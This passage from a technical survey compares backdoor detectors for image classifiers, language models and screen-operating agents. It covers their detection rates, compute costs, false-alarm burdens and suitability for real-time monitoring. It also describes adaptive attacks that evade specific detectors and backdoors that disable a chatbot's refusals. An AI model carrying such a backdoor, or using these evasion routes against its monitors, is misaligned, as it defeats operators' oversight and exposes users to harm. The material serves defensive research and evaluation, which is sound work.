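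BARBIE's designers report that it detected at least 84% of backdoored models for every attack in the main tests and flagged at most 3.7% of clean ones. If these figures hold up, they further weaken the first premise, because BARBIE is a feature detector that doesn't need the training data or any role in training.

### Outside ordinary image classification

Two tests from 2026 suggest that perturbation detectors don't transfer easily to other kinds of input. *STEP* (2026) compares STRIP, SCALE-UP and NEO on seven attacks against a speech model. STRIP reached an AUROC of almost 1.00 on two attacks that add a sound to the recording, but only about 0.76 on two that alter it in other ways. SCALE-UP scored 0.50 on all seven, because audio models routinely adjust recordings to a standard volume, which cancels the change the detector relies on.

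The image version of NEO is a segmentation detector that covers one region at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes. The audio version silences random stretches of a tenth of a second, and it too performed at chance level on all seven attacks. STRIP, a perturbation detector, clearly did better in this rare direct comparison with a detector that looks for a local trigger. The result doesn't justify the same conclusion for images, where a sticker occupies a definite place.

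*IDEA* (2026) tests detectors on AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. STRIP caught 94% of steps with a patch trigger at a false positive rate of 1.1%, but at most 17% of steps with any other kind of trigger. SCALE-UP never raised an alarm. Its score takes only a few values, and so many clean steps received the highest one that any threshold low enough to flag anything would have pushed false alarms too far above the 1% target. A coarse score can therefore be a problem in practice even when it usually ranks triggered inputs above clean ones.

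### Detectors against attacks

The table below combines these comparisons with the earlier results. "Measured" means that researchers other than the detector's designers tested it, though they were often promoting a rival detector. "Authors" means that the designers claim the result based on their own tests. "Untested" means that no study discussed so far gives a result.

| Attack | Features of training data | Features of live inputs | Perturbation | Segmentation | Trigger inversion |
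|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Measured: good | Authors: good | Measured: mostly good | Measured: mixed | Measured: mostly good |
| Blended over the whole picture | Measured: mixed | Authors: good | Measured: mixed | Untested | Measured: mostly good |
| Warp | Measured, but only as attack success | Authors: good | Measured: poor for STRIP | Measured: poor for Februus | Measured: good for newer methods |
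| Clean-label | Measured: good for SPECTRE | Authors: mostly good | Measured: mixed | Untested | Measured: mixed |
| Sample-specific | Measured: mixed | Measured: good for Beatrix | Measured: mixed | Authors: partial, for local triggers | Measured: good for newer methods |
| Source-specific | Measured: mixed | Measured: good for Beatrix | Measured: poor for STRIP | Authors: partial | Measured: mixed |
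| Adaptive | Measured: poor | Measured: TED evaded | Authors: poor | Authors: held against mild attacks | Authors: weakened |

A good result in a cell usually comes from only one or two detectors, so no single detector has the best result in every row of its column. Beatrix's entries in the source-specific and sample-specific rows rest partly on the same attack, which had both properties.

Under segmentation, the gap for blended patterns is more serious than the gap for clean-label attacks. A segmentation detector looks at the live picture, so it should treat a compact sticker the same way whether or not the attacker changed any training labels. A pattern blended over the whole picture, however, conflicts with the assumption that there is a region to cut out. Together with the poor result for warps, this gap leaves the third premise without support in the cases where its expected benefit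 is greatest.

Perturbation detectors have been tested often, and many of the results are poor. Feature detectors for live inputs have the best results overall, but most of those results come from the detectors' own designers. More independent tests might well produce worse results, as they did for detectors that work on training data.

### Adaptive attackers

The last row of the table matters most for security, since anyone can read how a published detector works. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, with about 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. In the remaining papers, even a perfect detection rate applies only to attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

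Papers that consider an adaptive attacker may still test their detectors too gently, because the detector's designers usually choose the attack and have little incentive to look for the most damaging one. TED, for example, withstood most of its designers' adaptive attacks but not some later ones. Tests should also report what the attacker gives up to evade the detector, because a detector still has some value if attackers can evade it only by making the trigger unreliable or lowering the model's ordinary accuracy.

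Ordinary test attacks can hide some of this weakness because they are conspicuous in at least one way. WaNet's warps are hard to see in the picture but leave clear traces in the features, while the Adaptive Blend attack tested by Qi and colleagues is easier to see but leaves fainter traces. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy their test attacks were, so a long list of attacks may test the same weakness repeatedly.

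This suggests combining detectors that rely on different traces. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TROJANZOO*, brought 12 attacks and 15 defences together on one platform. They found that most defences failed against adaptive attacks, but that combining complementary ones, such as inspecting the model and then filtering its inputs, made them considerably more robust. Input filters were also more likely to catch attacks with higher success rates. An attacker facing both checks has to hide the shortcut from the model inspector and keep the trigger from dominating the input image, which may make the attack less effective.

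A second detector can catch an attack that the first one misses, but it may not. In the feature-based tests by Zhang and colleagues, one attack was built to evade feature detectors. STRIP still detected it in 97% of CIFAR-10 models, but in fewer than 1% of traffic-sign models. The evidence for combining detectors is also old, and each added detector brings its own false alarms.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can detect certain backdoors from a model's weights, provided that a statistical problem called Sparse PCA detection is as hard as researchers believe.

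## What each kind of detector costs

Some detectors do most of their work once, and others do a little extra work on every input. If $S$ is the one-off cost, $c$ the extra cost per input and $n$ the number of inputs, then

$$\text{total cost} = S + n \cdot c .$$

Suppose a carmaker can either scan a finished sign classifier for an hour or add a live check that takes 10 milliseconds per picture. The scan takes as long as live checks on $3{,}600/0.01 = 360{,}000$ pictures. A camera that sends the classifier 30 pictures a second produces that many in three hours and 20 minutes, and after that the live check has taken more time than the scan. The gap is much wider if the carmaker puts the same classifier in 100,000 cars, because one scan covers them all but each car has to run its own live check.

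If both detectors have costs of both types, the break-even point is

$$n^* = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{c_2 - c_1},$$

where detector 1 costs more at the start and less per input. The formula compares only costs, and a defender may want both a scan and a live check. Total cost also differs from delay, since a car may have enough computing power for a check but not enough time to wait for it.

### Counting the operations

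Running times depend on the computer, so it helps to count operations first, measured in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. Training also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights, so each training example takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes.

For feature detectors that clean training data, nearly all the computation is training. Training a network on 50,000 images 100 times each takes the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes. Reading the features afterwards takes 50,000, or about 0.3% of that. If a company was going to train the network anyway, the only substantial extra computation is a second training run. Spectral Signatures always requires one, but Activation Clustering can avoid it if its less computationally demanding tests find no poison.

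Feature detectors for live inputs add very little computation per picture, because the network computes the features anyway. The Mahalanobis score of Xian and colleagues multiplies 512 features by a 512 × 512 matrix. That takes about 262,000 multiplications, compared with hundreds of millions for one pass through ResNet-18. TED compares each picture with all its stored examples at every layer, so it needs more memory and computation.

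Perturbation detectors need little computation to set up but a lot for each input. Setting STRIP's threshold with 1,000 clean pictures and 100 overlays each takes 100,000 forward passes, far fewer than training a network. Every live picture then needs up to 100 more passes. This number can change when researchers adapt a method to other data. For time series, *TimeGuard* keeps STRIP's 100 overlays, drawn from a pool of 10,000 clean samples, but runs TeCo with four corruptions at four strengths, which makes 16 altered copies instead of 75.

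Running the copies as a batch shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If customers' pictures already keep a server's processor fully busy, adding ten overlays per picture would cut the number of pictures it can handle to about one eleventh.

The copies take more computation when each one has to go through a larger system. *When the World Lies* (2026) tests STRIP on a controller that plans its actions with a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. With eight overlays, every step needs nine full planning runs instead of one, which is impractical for real-time control, according to the paper. Blending the hidden-layer features instead of the observations took a fraction of the computation and separated patch triggers from clean inputs equally well, with an AUROC of 1.00.

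Segmentation detectors vary most in how much they compute for each picture. SentiNet's two pasting tests need at least 200 forward passes in addition to the saliency maps. Februus needs one saliency map, one call to its generator and a second classification. BDMAE calls an autoencoder about 50 times. TrojanDec computes 324 embeddings, plus a diffusion run for each picture it repairs. One call to a large generative model can take more compute than many runs of a small classifier.

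Trigger inversion runs once and adds no computation per live input. The computation it needs depends on the number of classes, optimisation steps per class and images per step. For 43 classes of traffic sign, 1,000 steps per class and 32 images per step, the search processes about 1.4 million images forwards and backwards, which is more than a quarter of the computation in the training run described above.

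| Kind of detector | One-off work | Work per live input | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of training data | One or two training runs, one forward pass per example | None | Training data and access to hidden layers |
| Features of live inputs | Forward passes for the clean reference set | Comparison with stored features | Access to hidden layers, clean data, memory |
| Perturbation | Setting a threshold | 5 to about 190 forward passes for the detectors above | Often clean data |
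| Segmentation | Sometimes training a generative model | One saliency map or up to hundreds of altered copies, often a generative model | Clean data or a ready-made generative model |
| Trigger inversion | A search for each class, or one joint search | None | Usually the weights and some clean images |

Some of these requirements, such as access to the weights, can rule out a method even if it runs fast. Abad and colleagues also found that many defences rely on auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch.

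### What the largest comparison measured

Abad and colleagues report that only about 5% of the 183 papers they reviewed give an execution time. They timed the defences in their own comparison with and without a backdoor. Spectral Signatures took about the same time in both cases. Some other defences ran faster on clean models. Others ran slower, probably because they keep searching or checking when they find nothing unusual.

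Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within 10 hours, probably on ImageNet-1K, since all three have results for CIFAR-100. Some runs on ImageNet-1K also failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Compatibility Clustering and Spectral Signatures both look for poisoned training data, so two methods with the same task can differ greatly in the computing resources they need. PDB was one of the better defences on CIFAR-100, but a defender with a larger dataset may not be able to run it.

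The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or nearly an hour and a half each on average. This total excludes Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and runs that timed out. The study didn't test segmentation, so it has no timings for that method.

A single time per run also combines the two parts of the cost formula. SCALE-UP's time grows with the number of pictures it checks and Spectral Signatures' time grows with the size of the training set, so which one looks faster depends partly on how many test pictures the researchers used.

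### Searching every class

Trigger inversion has some of the best evidence on running time, because several teams have timed different methods on the same models. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, BAN took 56 seconds, BTI-DBF 77 seconds and FeatureRE 298 seconds. On DenseNet121, another network design, BAN took 134 seconds and FeatureRE 6,054 seconds, about 45 times as long.

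On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, BAN took 1,133 seconds and BTI-DBF took 5,793. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute BAN's speed to not searching each class separately, but this can't be the whole explanation, because BTI-DBF doesn't search them separately either. BTI-DBF has to train a program that generates triggers, a step BAN leaves out.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) shows how quickly the running time of a class-by-class search can grow. Neural Cleanse took 2.3 seconds per sample on handwritten digits, 75 on traffic signs and 250 on faces. The number of classes rises only from 10 for digits to 43 for traffic signs, so larger pictures or networks probably also added to the time. The paper's own screening step, which doesn't go through the classes, took 0.14 to 0.53 seconds.

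That screening step passes suspicious samples to a slower second step, which took 541 seconds on faces, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse. The two steps together save time only if the first rarely flags a sample.

### Reading only the final layer

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, avoid searching altogether. Their detector, DFBScanner, inspects the weights of a network's final layer, which gives class $i$ the score

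$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i .$$

Here $h$ holds the input's features, $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. For the backdoor to work, the target class must get the highest score whenever the trigger is present. Training often achieves this by raising that class's weights, its bias or both, which makes them look different from those of the other classes. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this layer has 5,120 weights and 10 biases, out of about 11 million parameters in total.

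DFBScanner calculates up to 62 measures of these numbers, such as the average weight and the size of the bias, and combines them into an anomaly score for each class. If the pattern of scores differs too much from the average pattern for clean models, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target. It needs no pictures or forward passes.

Yu and colleagues timed it against several other methods that inspect finished models:

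| Detector | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Traffic signs, 43 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6.4 minutes | 73 minutes | Over 24 hours |
| FeatureRE | 6.3 minutes | 48 minutes | 14 hours |
| BARBIE | 2.9 minutes | 60 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| MMBD | 16 seconds | 66 seconds | 30 minutes |
| DFBScanner | 1.1 milliseconds | 1.0 milliseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |

DFBScanner ran on an ordinary processor and the others ran on graphics processors, so DFBScanner had no hardware advantage. It took about 5 milliseconds even on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

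Yu and colleagues built more than 5,000 backdoored models, but the headline detection rate of 97.17% and false positive rate of 0.95% come from a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On the larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was 97.22% and the false positive rate was 4.19%. In the smaller test, BARBIE flagged 59% of clean models, although its designers had reported at most 3.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because their clean models were more varied.

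The one-millisecond figure excludes the time to load the model and the time Yu and colleagues spent training 1,024 models, 160 clean and 864 backdoored, to choose the measures and set the thresholds. The fastest version uses a separate selection of measures for each combination of network design and dataset. With all 62 measures, a check took 0.73 seconds on average, almost 700 times as long but still much less time than a search.

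A defender with many models may not need reference models to set the detection threshold. In one test, Yu and colleagues used DFBScanner to compare the models in a batch with one another and look for outliers. It found 51 of 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This could suit a website that hosts many similar models, but a carmaker with only one model for reading road signs would have nothing to compare it with.

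Inspecting so little of the network also makes DFBScanner easier to evade. Yu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack designed to defeat the assumption that a backdoor leaves traces in the final layer, and detection fell to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The adaptation lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3, which many attackers would probably accept.

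### Training models to train a detector

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) designed ArcGen for models with hidden weights. It also takes little work to use but a lot to prepare. It feeds a fixed set of inputs to the suspect model, and a small network then uses the resulting class probabilities to classify the model as clean or backdoored. Both the inputs and the small network have to be learned from examples of clean and backdoored models.

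For each dataset in the main tests, the researchers trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored models in each of three network designs, or 1,536 in total. At 15 minutes per model on one graphics processor, that is 384 processor-hours, or 48 hours on their eight RTX 4090 cards. Training the detector took another 3.5 hours for traffic signs. The defender also needs data similar to the suspect model's training data, and the researchers set aside 45% of each training set for this.

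In the cost formula, $n$ is now the number of models instead of pictures. Compared with a scan that takes one processor-hour per model, ArcGen makes up the processor time spent on its example models after 384 checks. A large hosting site could check that many models, but a company that buys one model a year would not. Each detector also works only for a fixed number of classes, so the defender has to train a new one for a task with a different number.

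This computation does give ArcGen some ability to detect backdoors in network designs it was not trained on. For patch backdoors on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 on the three designs used in its training and 0.75 to 0.88 on three others. MNTD, an older detector of the same type, scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the first group and 0.52 to 0.58 on the second. A defender could instead train 512 new models for each unfamiliar design, but that would take another 16 hours on eight cards per design.

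### The cost of acting on an alarm

A live detector's false alarms add to its cost if the defender tries to repair flagged pictures. If the detector costs $c_d$ per picture, flags a share $f$ of all pictures and each repair costs $c_r$, the average cost per picture is

$$c = c_d + f\,c_r .$$

*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of repair on an A100 graphics processor. ZIP, which restores the whole picture with a diffusion model, took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds. FIRE, the paper's own method, instead estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts the hidden-layer features and subtracts that shift. It took 12 to 26 milliseconds per flagged picture, after about 0.2 seconds of preparation with 100 clean pictures.

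If the false positive rate were 5% and almost no pictures contained real triggers, ZIP would add about 70 milliseconds to the average processing time per picture. FIRE would add about one millisecond, nearly all of it spent repairing clean pictures.

FIRE has to see some triggered pictures before it works well. On the first one, it restored the correct label more often than ZIP in only 9 of 21 test settings, but by the tenth it did better in all 21. A defender who can't tolerate several early mistakes, or who has no access to the hidden layers, may still prefer ZIP even though it is slower.

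Batching can change which restoration method is faster. *BDFirewall* (2025) reports that ZIP took 7.5 seconds to restore a single picture, while SampDetox, another diffusion method, took 0.4. In batches of 64, ZIP took only 0.6 seconds per picture and SampDetox took 1.9, because ZIP's software packs 64 small pictures into one large image before restoring them. BDFirewall, the paper's own method, was the fastest in both cases, at 0.12 seconds for a single picture and 0.01 per picture in a batch. A company checking stored photographs can use batches, but a car must process each sign as it appears.

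### Kind of detector or particular design?

The kind of detector largely determines when the computation happens. Trigger inversion and training-data filters run once, while perturbation and segmentation detectors add work to every input. The amount of computation depends more on the design, especially on how often the detector repeats its slowest step. FeatureRE and BAN both inspect trained models using gradients and feature masks, yet one took 45 times as long as the other on the same network.

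*TED++* describes the detection of triggered inputs as "highly computationally efficient" compared with other techniques. That is a fair description of a feature detector that adds one distance calculation to a forward pass, but it fits SentiNet poorly. Even a live check that uses little compute per input can use more in total than a scan if there are enough inputs. The second premise, that perturbation uses little enough compute for live use, can therefore be tested only for a particular detector, number of perturbed copies and model.

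Comparing times from different papers can easily mislead. ZIP took about five times as long in the *BDFirewall* test as in the one by Ahlers and colleagues. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse took 75 seconds per sample in *Isolate Trigger* and 73 minutes per model in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Its designers needed 5.2 hours for a model with 1,283 classes, while Yu and colleagues needed over 24 hours for one with 200. Differences in hardware, network size, image size and stopping rules can produce gaps like these.

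Ratios of running times within one experiment are more reliable than times in seconds. Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers report the running time with a defence alongside the time without one, on identical hardware. For a live detector, the report should also include the number of inputs and the batch size, because readers can't separate $S$ from $c$ without them.

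## What real-time monitoring requires

To run on live inputs, a detector must finish within a delay that users accept, raise few false alarms and work with whatever access the operator has to the model. The operator also needs a plan for handling the inputs that the detector flags.

The acceptable delay varies with the product. A sign reader that receives 30 pictures a second has about 33 milliseconds for each one. Chatbot users already wait several seconds for an answer and may not notice another half-second. But if the check can't start until the answer is complete, the service must either hold the text back until the check ends or show it and perhaps withdraw it later.

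### One real alarm in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot receives one million queries a day and ten of them carry a trigger. A detector catches all ten and has a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 clean queries, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F},$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, $T$ is the true positive rate and $F$ is the false positive rate. Here $T$ is already 1, so only a lower $F$ can help. For half the alarms to be real, $F$ would have to fall to about 0.001%, or ten false alarms a day.

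If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm, 10,000 alarms take 167 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 people. An automatic response makes the same false positive rate more manageable. If the service sends every flagged query to a second, trusted model that needs five seconds of computing per answer, the total is about 14 hours of processor time a day, and most users whose queries the detector wrongly flagged would notice only a delay.

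Lowering a detector's false positive rate usually means missing more attacks. *IDEA* tested its own detector for screen-operating agents at target false positive rates of 1% and 0.5%. At the lower target, the share of attacks using a faint full-screen trigger that it caught fell from 90% to 57%.

A lower target false-alarm rate also requires more clean data. To set its threshold, the detector sorts the scores of $n$ clean inputs and takes the one with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. That rank exists only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$, so a target of 1% requires 99 clean inputs and a target of 0.001% requires 99,999. The guarantee holds only on average over the clean samples the defender might have drawn. In the worst of 20 random splits, the detector flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%, at a target of 1%. The stricter rule of Xian and colleagues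 limits the risk of an unlucky draw but requires far more clean inputs.

### Scoring an answer instead of asking again

An image classifier can classify an altered image in one forward pass. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass per token, so generating a new answer to an altered prompt can take hundreds of passes. Scoring existing text takes only one pass, because the model can process all the tokens together.

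Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, argue that detectors which repeatedly query a model with noisy inputs are too slow for real-time services. Their own detector scores the model's written reasoning twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. For each token $r_t$ it calculates

$$s_t = \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r_{<t}$ is the reasoning up to that point. The service already has the first probability from writing the answer, and one extra pass gives the second for every token. STAR then keeps a running total,

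$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + s_t - 2),$$

and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 8.5. It skips the first ten tokens because they have too little context.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. With natural logarithms, $s_t$ is 6.8 and the total rises by 4.8, so two such tokens in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A token with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 has an $s_t$ of about 1 and lowers the total by 1. The idea is that a trigger makes the model produce tokens it would otherwise hardly ever produce.

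STAR caught nearly all attacks on two models with 8 billion parameters at a false positive rate of 5%, which would mean 50,000 false alarms a day in the chatbot example. Its fixed threshold was less reliable. In one test on school mathematics, STAR's scores separated attacks from clean inputs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9997), but the threshold was in the wrong place, so the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.61.

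The tests also cover a different kind of attack from most of those discussed so far. The model learns from the prompt to reason wrongly when a trigger appears, and its weights stay clean. Park and colleagues expect STAR to work on backdoors from training, but did not test this.

STAR was faster than ONION, an older detector that removes the words of a prompt one by one and uses a language model to measure how fluent the remaining text is. A nonsense trigger word makes a sentence less fluent, so removing it should produce an unusually large improvement. On the mathematics problems, STAR took 0.21 seconds and ONION took 8.95, about 42 times as long. On shorter commonsense questions, STAR took 0.12 seconds and ONION took 0.69, less than six times as long.

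ONION's speed depends on which model measures fluency. In this comparison, its time on the mathematics problems rose to 45 seconds with a 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that Park and colleagues used the protected model to measure fluency. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, ran ONION with GPT-2, a much smaller model, and it was the fastest of the four detectors they timed.

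These timings don't directly test the argument about noisy queries. ONION alters the input but measures the fluency of the text, so it doesn't need a new answer from the protected model. The other detector in the comparison, Chain-of-Scrutiny, prompts the model to check its own reasoning and took 1.15 seconds on the mathematics problems. STAR is arguably closer to a perturbation detector than either, since it removes the prompt and measures the change in the answer's probability. It is fast because it makes only one altered copy and doesn't need a new answer.

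### Watching the answer as it appears

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs no extra passes. It monitors the probability of each token as the model generates it, and stops the answer when more than ten tokens in a row have probabilities above 0.99. Ordinary answers tend to contain points where several continuations are plausible, and each one resets the count.

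A backdoor with one fixed output tends to lack such points because the model has been trained on that output so often. If an attacker alters 10% of 10,000 training examples, three passes through the data train the model on the attacker's text 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times.

The average time per query was 5.42 seconds without a defence, 5.44 with ConfGuard and 10.94 with ONION. The ONION figure includes the time taken to generate a second answer, which probably accounts for most of the increase, because Wang and colleagues gave the filtered prompt back to the model to see whether the backdoor still worked. ONION caught few attacks in these tests, between 4% and 20% on average, partly because most of the triggers were sentence structures or writing styles rather than single odd words.

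ConfGuard's average detection rates ranged from 94% to almost 100% across three models and three datasets, but its average false positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. At a million queries a day, those rates would produce between 14,000 and 186,000 false alarms. The 18.6% rate came from Qwen on a set of commonsense questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already been trained on those questions or similar ones, which would make its clean answers unusually confident too. Requiring a longer run of confident tokens reduced false alarms on two datasets while missing almost no additional attacks, but on the commonsense questions it soon led to missed attacks.

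ConfGuard monitors only the model's output and doesn't belong to any of the three kinds of detector compared in this report. A customer can run it if the service returns the probability of each token the model generates. It also needs the attacker's output to be fairly long and nearly always the same.

### Testing whether the model still refuses

Some backdoors switch off a chatbot's safety training, so the model complies with any harmful request that contains the trigger. ConfGuard would probably miss many of these attacks, because the output varies with the request.

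BEAT, the detector in *Probe Before You Talk*, looks for the loss of refusals instead. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, called the probe, and stores ten of its refusals. When a new input arrives, BEAT does the following:

1. Join the input to the probe and sample ten answers, each cut off after ten tokens.
2. Turn these answers and the stored ones into vectors that represent their meaning.
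3. Calculate how far the new set of answers lies from the stored set, and flag the input if the distance is too large.

An ordinary question hardly changes the refusals. An input with a trigger tends to make the model start answering the probe as well.

This is a form of perturbation, but it reverses the logic of STRIP, which checks whether answers stay the same when the input changes. Yi and colleagues also tried a version of STRIP, adding a harmless question to each input and measuring how the first word of the answer changed. The scores for triggered and clean inputs overlapped too much to be useful.

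BEAT needs only the text of the answers. Sampling ten answers one after another took 2.78 seconds, while sampling them as a batch took 0.67 seconds. The whole BEAT check took about 0.9 seconds per input. Batching helps BEAT more than it would help STRIP, whose copies all differ, because BEAT's ten answers continue the same prompt and the model can share the work of reading it.

With thresholds set on 100 clean inputs, BEAT detected 99% to 100% of triggered inputs and flagged 5% to 8% of clean ones. ONION was faster, but its detection rate averaged only 46% to 62% at a 5% false positive rate.

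BEAT is fast partly because it samples only the first ten tokens, on the assumption that they show whether the model is refusing. An adaptive attack on this assumption reduced the AUROC from nearly 1.00 to 0.47. Sampling 50 tokens restored it to 0.96, but the model must then generate five times as much text for every check. In another attack, an attacker who knew the probe reduced the AUROC to 0.43. A defender can make this attack harder by keeping the probe secret and changing it often.

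### Scrambling the question

Some models answer questions about pictures. For example, a car's assistant might be given a photograph of a warning sign and asked whether to stop. A clean model's answer should depend on both the picture and the question, but a backdoored model's answer may hardly depend on the question when the picture contains a trigger.

Rong, Huang and colleagues present a detector called Trap on Text in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (AAAI 2026). The detector leaves the image unchanged, replaces every token of the question with a random one and queries the model again. If the two answers share a phrase, it also compares the average entropy of the model's token probabilities in each answer. It flags the input if the entropy has hardly changed, because a clean model should become less certain when the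 question is nonsense.

Like STRIP, Trap on Text detects backdoors by perturbing the input, but it alters the part that doesn't contain the trigger, so it can handle a trigger that covers the whole picture. In tests with two models, two datasets, and both patch and blended triggers, it cut attack success from over 90% to at most 0.3% and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. When the attacker trained the model to vary its wording, so that its answers no longer had to share a phrase, at most 4.5% of attacks succeeded.

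The unchanged accuracy suggests few false alarms, but Rong and colleagues don't report a false positive rate or explain how they counted clean inputs that the detector flagged. They don't report a running time either. The method needs one extra answer for each input, so it should roughly double the computation. Response time could increase by less, because the scrambled question doesn't depend on the first answer and the model can process both questions at once. Requests such as "describe this picture" may cause false alarms, since a clean model might describe the picture whatever the text says.

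### Agents that operate a screen

*IDEA* provides the most direct comparison of feature and perturbation detectors in a live system. In its tests, an agent receives a screenshot and an instruction at each step and chooses an action, such as a click. The simplest successful detector is a Mahalanobis screen. Before the agent acts, the screen calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the 2,048 hidden-layer features that will produce the action and the average for clean steps. This makes it a feature detector, like the live checks on image classifiers.

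The IDEA detector uses this screening test to decide which steps go through a slower audit, with a looser threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceed. The audit perturbs the input and measures the change in hidden-layer features instead of answers. It gives the agent up to four new instructions that name other items on the screen, and it blurs up to four regions, one at a time. On a clean step, a new instruction should change the features considerably, so a small change suggests that something other than the instruction controls the action. An unusually large change after blurring one region is also suspicious.

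These are the shares of successful attacks that each detector caught at a target false positive rate of 1%:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis screen | IDEA | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Pop-up banner | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch in a random place | 53.2% | 96.2% | 0% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.1% | 89.8% | 0.6% |
| Patch that makes the agent type text | 100% | 99.9% | 0.5% |

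TeCo, which corrupts the whole screenshot repeatedly, was both ineffective and slow. It took 12.9 to 15.4 seconds per step, although the agent itself needed only 0.65. The gate took 0.034 seconds and the audit 0.79. Since only about 3% of the clean steps in the timing test went to the audit, the average extra time was

$$0.034 + 0.03 \times 0.79 \approx 0.058 \text{ seconds}.$$

The average overhead was 9.3% in one test and 9.8% in another. Running the audit on every step would have more than doubled the time per step, to 1.4 seconds.

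The researchers chose IDEA's final scoring rule after seeing results for these five triggers, so the table is somewhat favourable to IDEA. They then tested the fixed rule on two new backdoored agents. When the trigger was a noise pattern repeated across the image, the Mahalanobis screen caught 99.8% of attacks and IDEA caught 97.5%. When it was a randomly placed patch, tested on a larger model, the Mahalanobis screen caught only 30% and IDEA caught 88%. The slower IDEA audit is therefore worth running mainly for triggers that leave the hidden-layer features looking fairly normal.

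IDEA sends each flagged step to a person, along with the screen region that seems to control the action. It doesn't have the agent retry the step, because a backdoored agent could repeat the attack. The region was centred on the trigger in 86% to 99% of correct alarms for three of the triggers, but in only 49% for the one that made the agent type text.

False alarms add up over a long task. IDEA flagged about 0.7% of clean steps, so if false alarms were independent, a 50-step task would have about a 30% chance of at least one interruption. In practice, false alarms cluster on unusual screens, so a person who works with an unusual program might see them constantly, while most users would hardly see any.

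### When perturbation is light

| Detector | Signal | Kind | Access to the model | Extra time in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | How much the prompt raises the probability of the reasoning | Close to perturbation | Token probabilities with and without the prompt | 0.09 to 0.48 seconds |
| ONION | Gain in fluency when a word is removed | Alters the input but reads fluency | None if a separate model measures fluency | 0.7 to 67 seconds in the STAR tests |
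| ConfGuard | Long run of near-certain tokens | Output monitor | Probability of each written token | 0.02 seconds |
| BEAT | Fewer refusals of a harmful probe | Perturbation | Text only | About 0.9 seconds |
| Trap on Text | Same confident answer to a scrambled question | Perturbation | Answers and token probabilities | One more answer; no time reported |
| Mahalanobis screen | Distance from clean hidden-layer features | Feature | Hidden layers | 0.034 seconds |
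| IDEA | The same distance, then the effect of new instructions and blurring | Feature, then perturbation | Hidden layers and control of the input | About 0.06 seconds on average |

Input perturbation takes little compute when a few altered copies are enough and each needs only one short pass, as with STRIP's ten overlays on a small traffic-sign classifier. The compute can also be acceptable with a language model if the copies share a prompt and the detector uses only the first few words of each answer, or if it scores an existing answer. Perturbation takes a lot of compute when every copy needs a complete answer or a full step by an agent. The second premise, that perturbation suits live monitoring because it takes little compute, therefore holds for some classifiers but not for live systems in general.

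A single-pass feature check is usually lighter if the operator can read the hidden layers. On the same agent, the Mahalanobis screen was roughly 400 times as fast as TeCo and caught far more attacks. An operator who receives only text can't run a feature check, so BEAT's 0.9 seconds may be acceptable. If the service also returns token probabilities, ConfGuard is lighter still, but only for attacks with a fixed output.

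Operators with full access can combine the two methods, as IDEA does, by checking the features of every input and perturbing only the unusual ones. Detection then depends on the feature check flagging nearly all triggered inputs for the slower perturbation test. In the main tests, IDEA's feature check flagged 98% to 100% of triggered steps. An input whose trigger left its features looking ordinary would never reach the perturbation test, however sensitive that test was.
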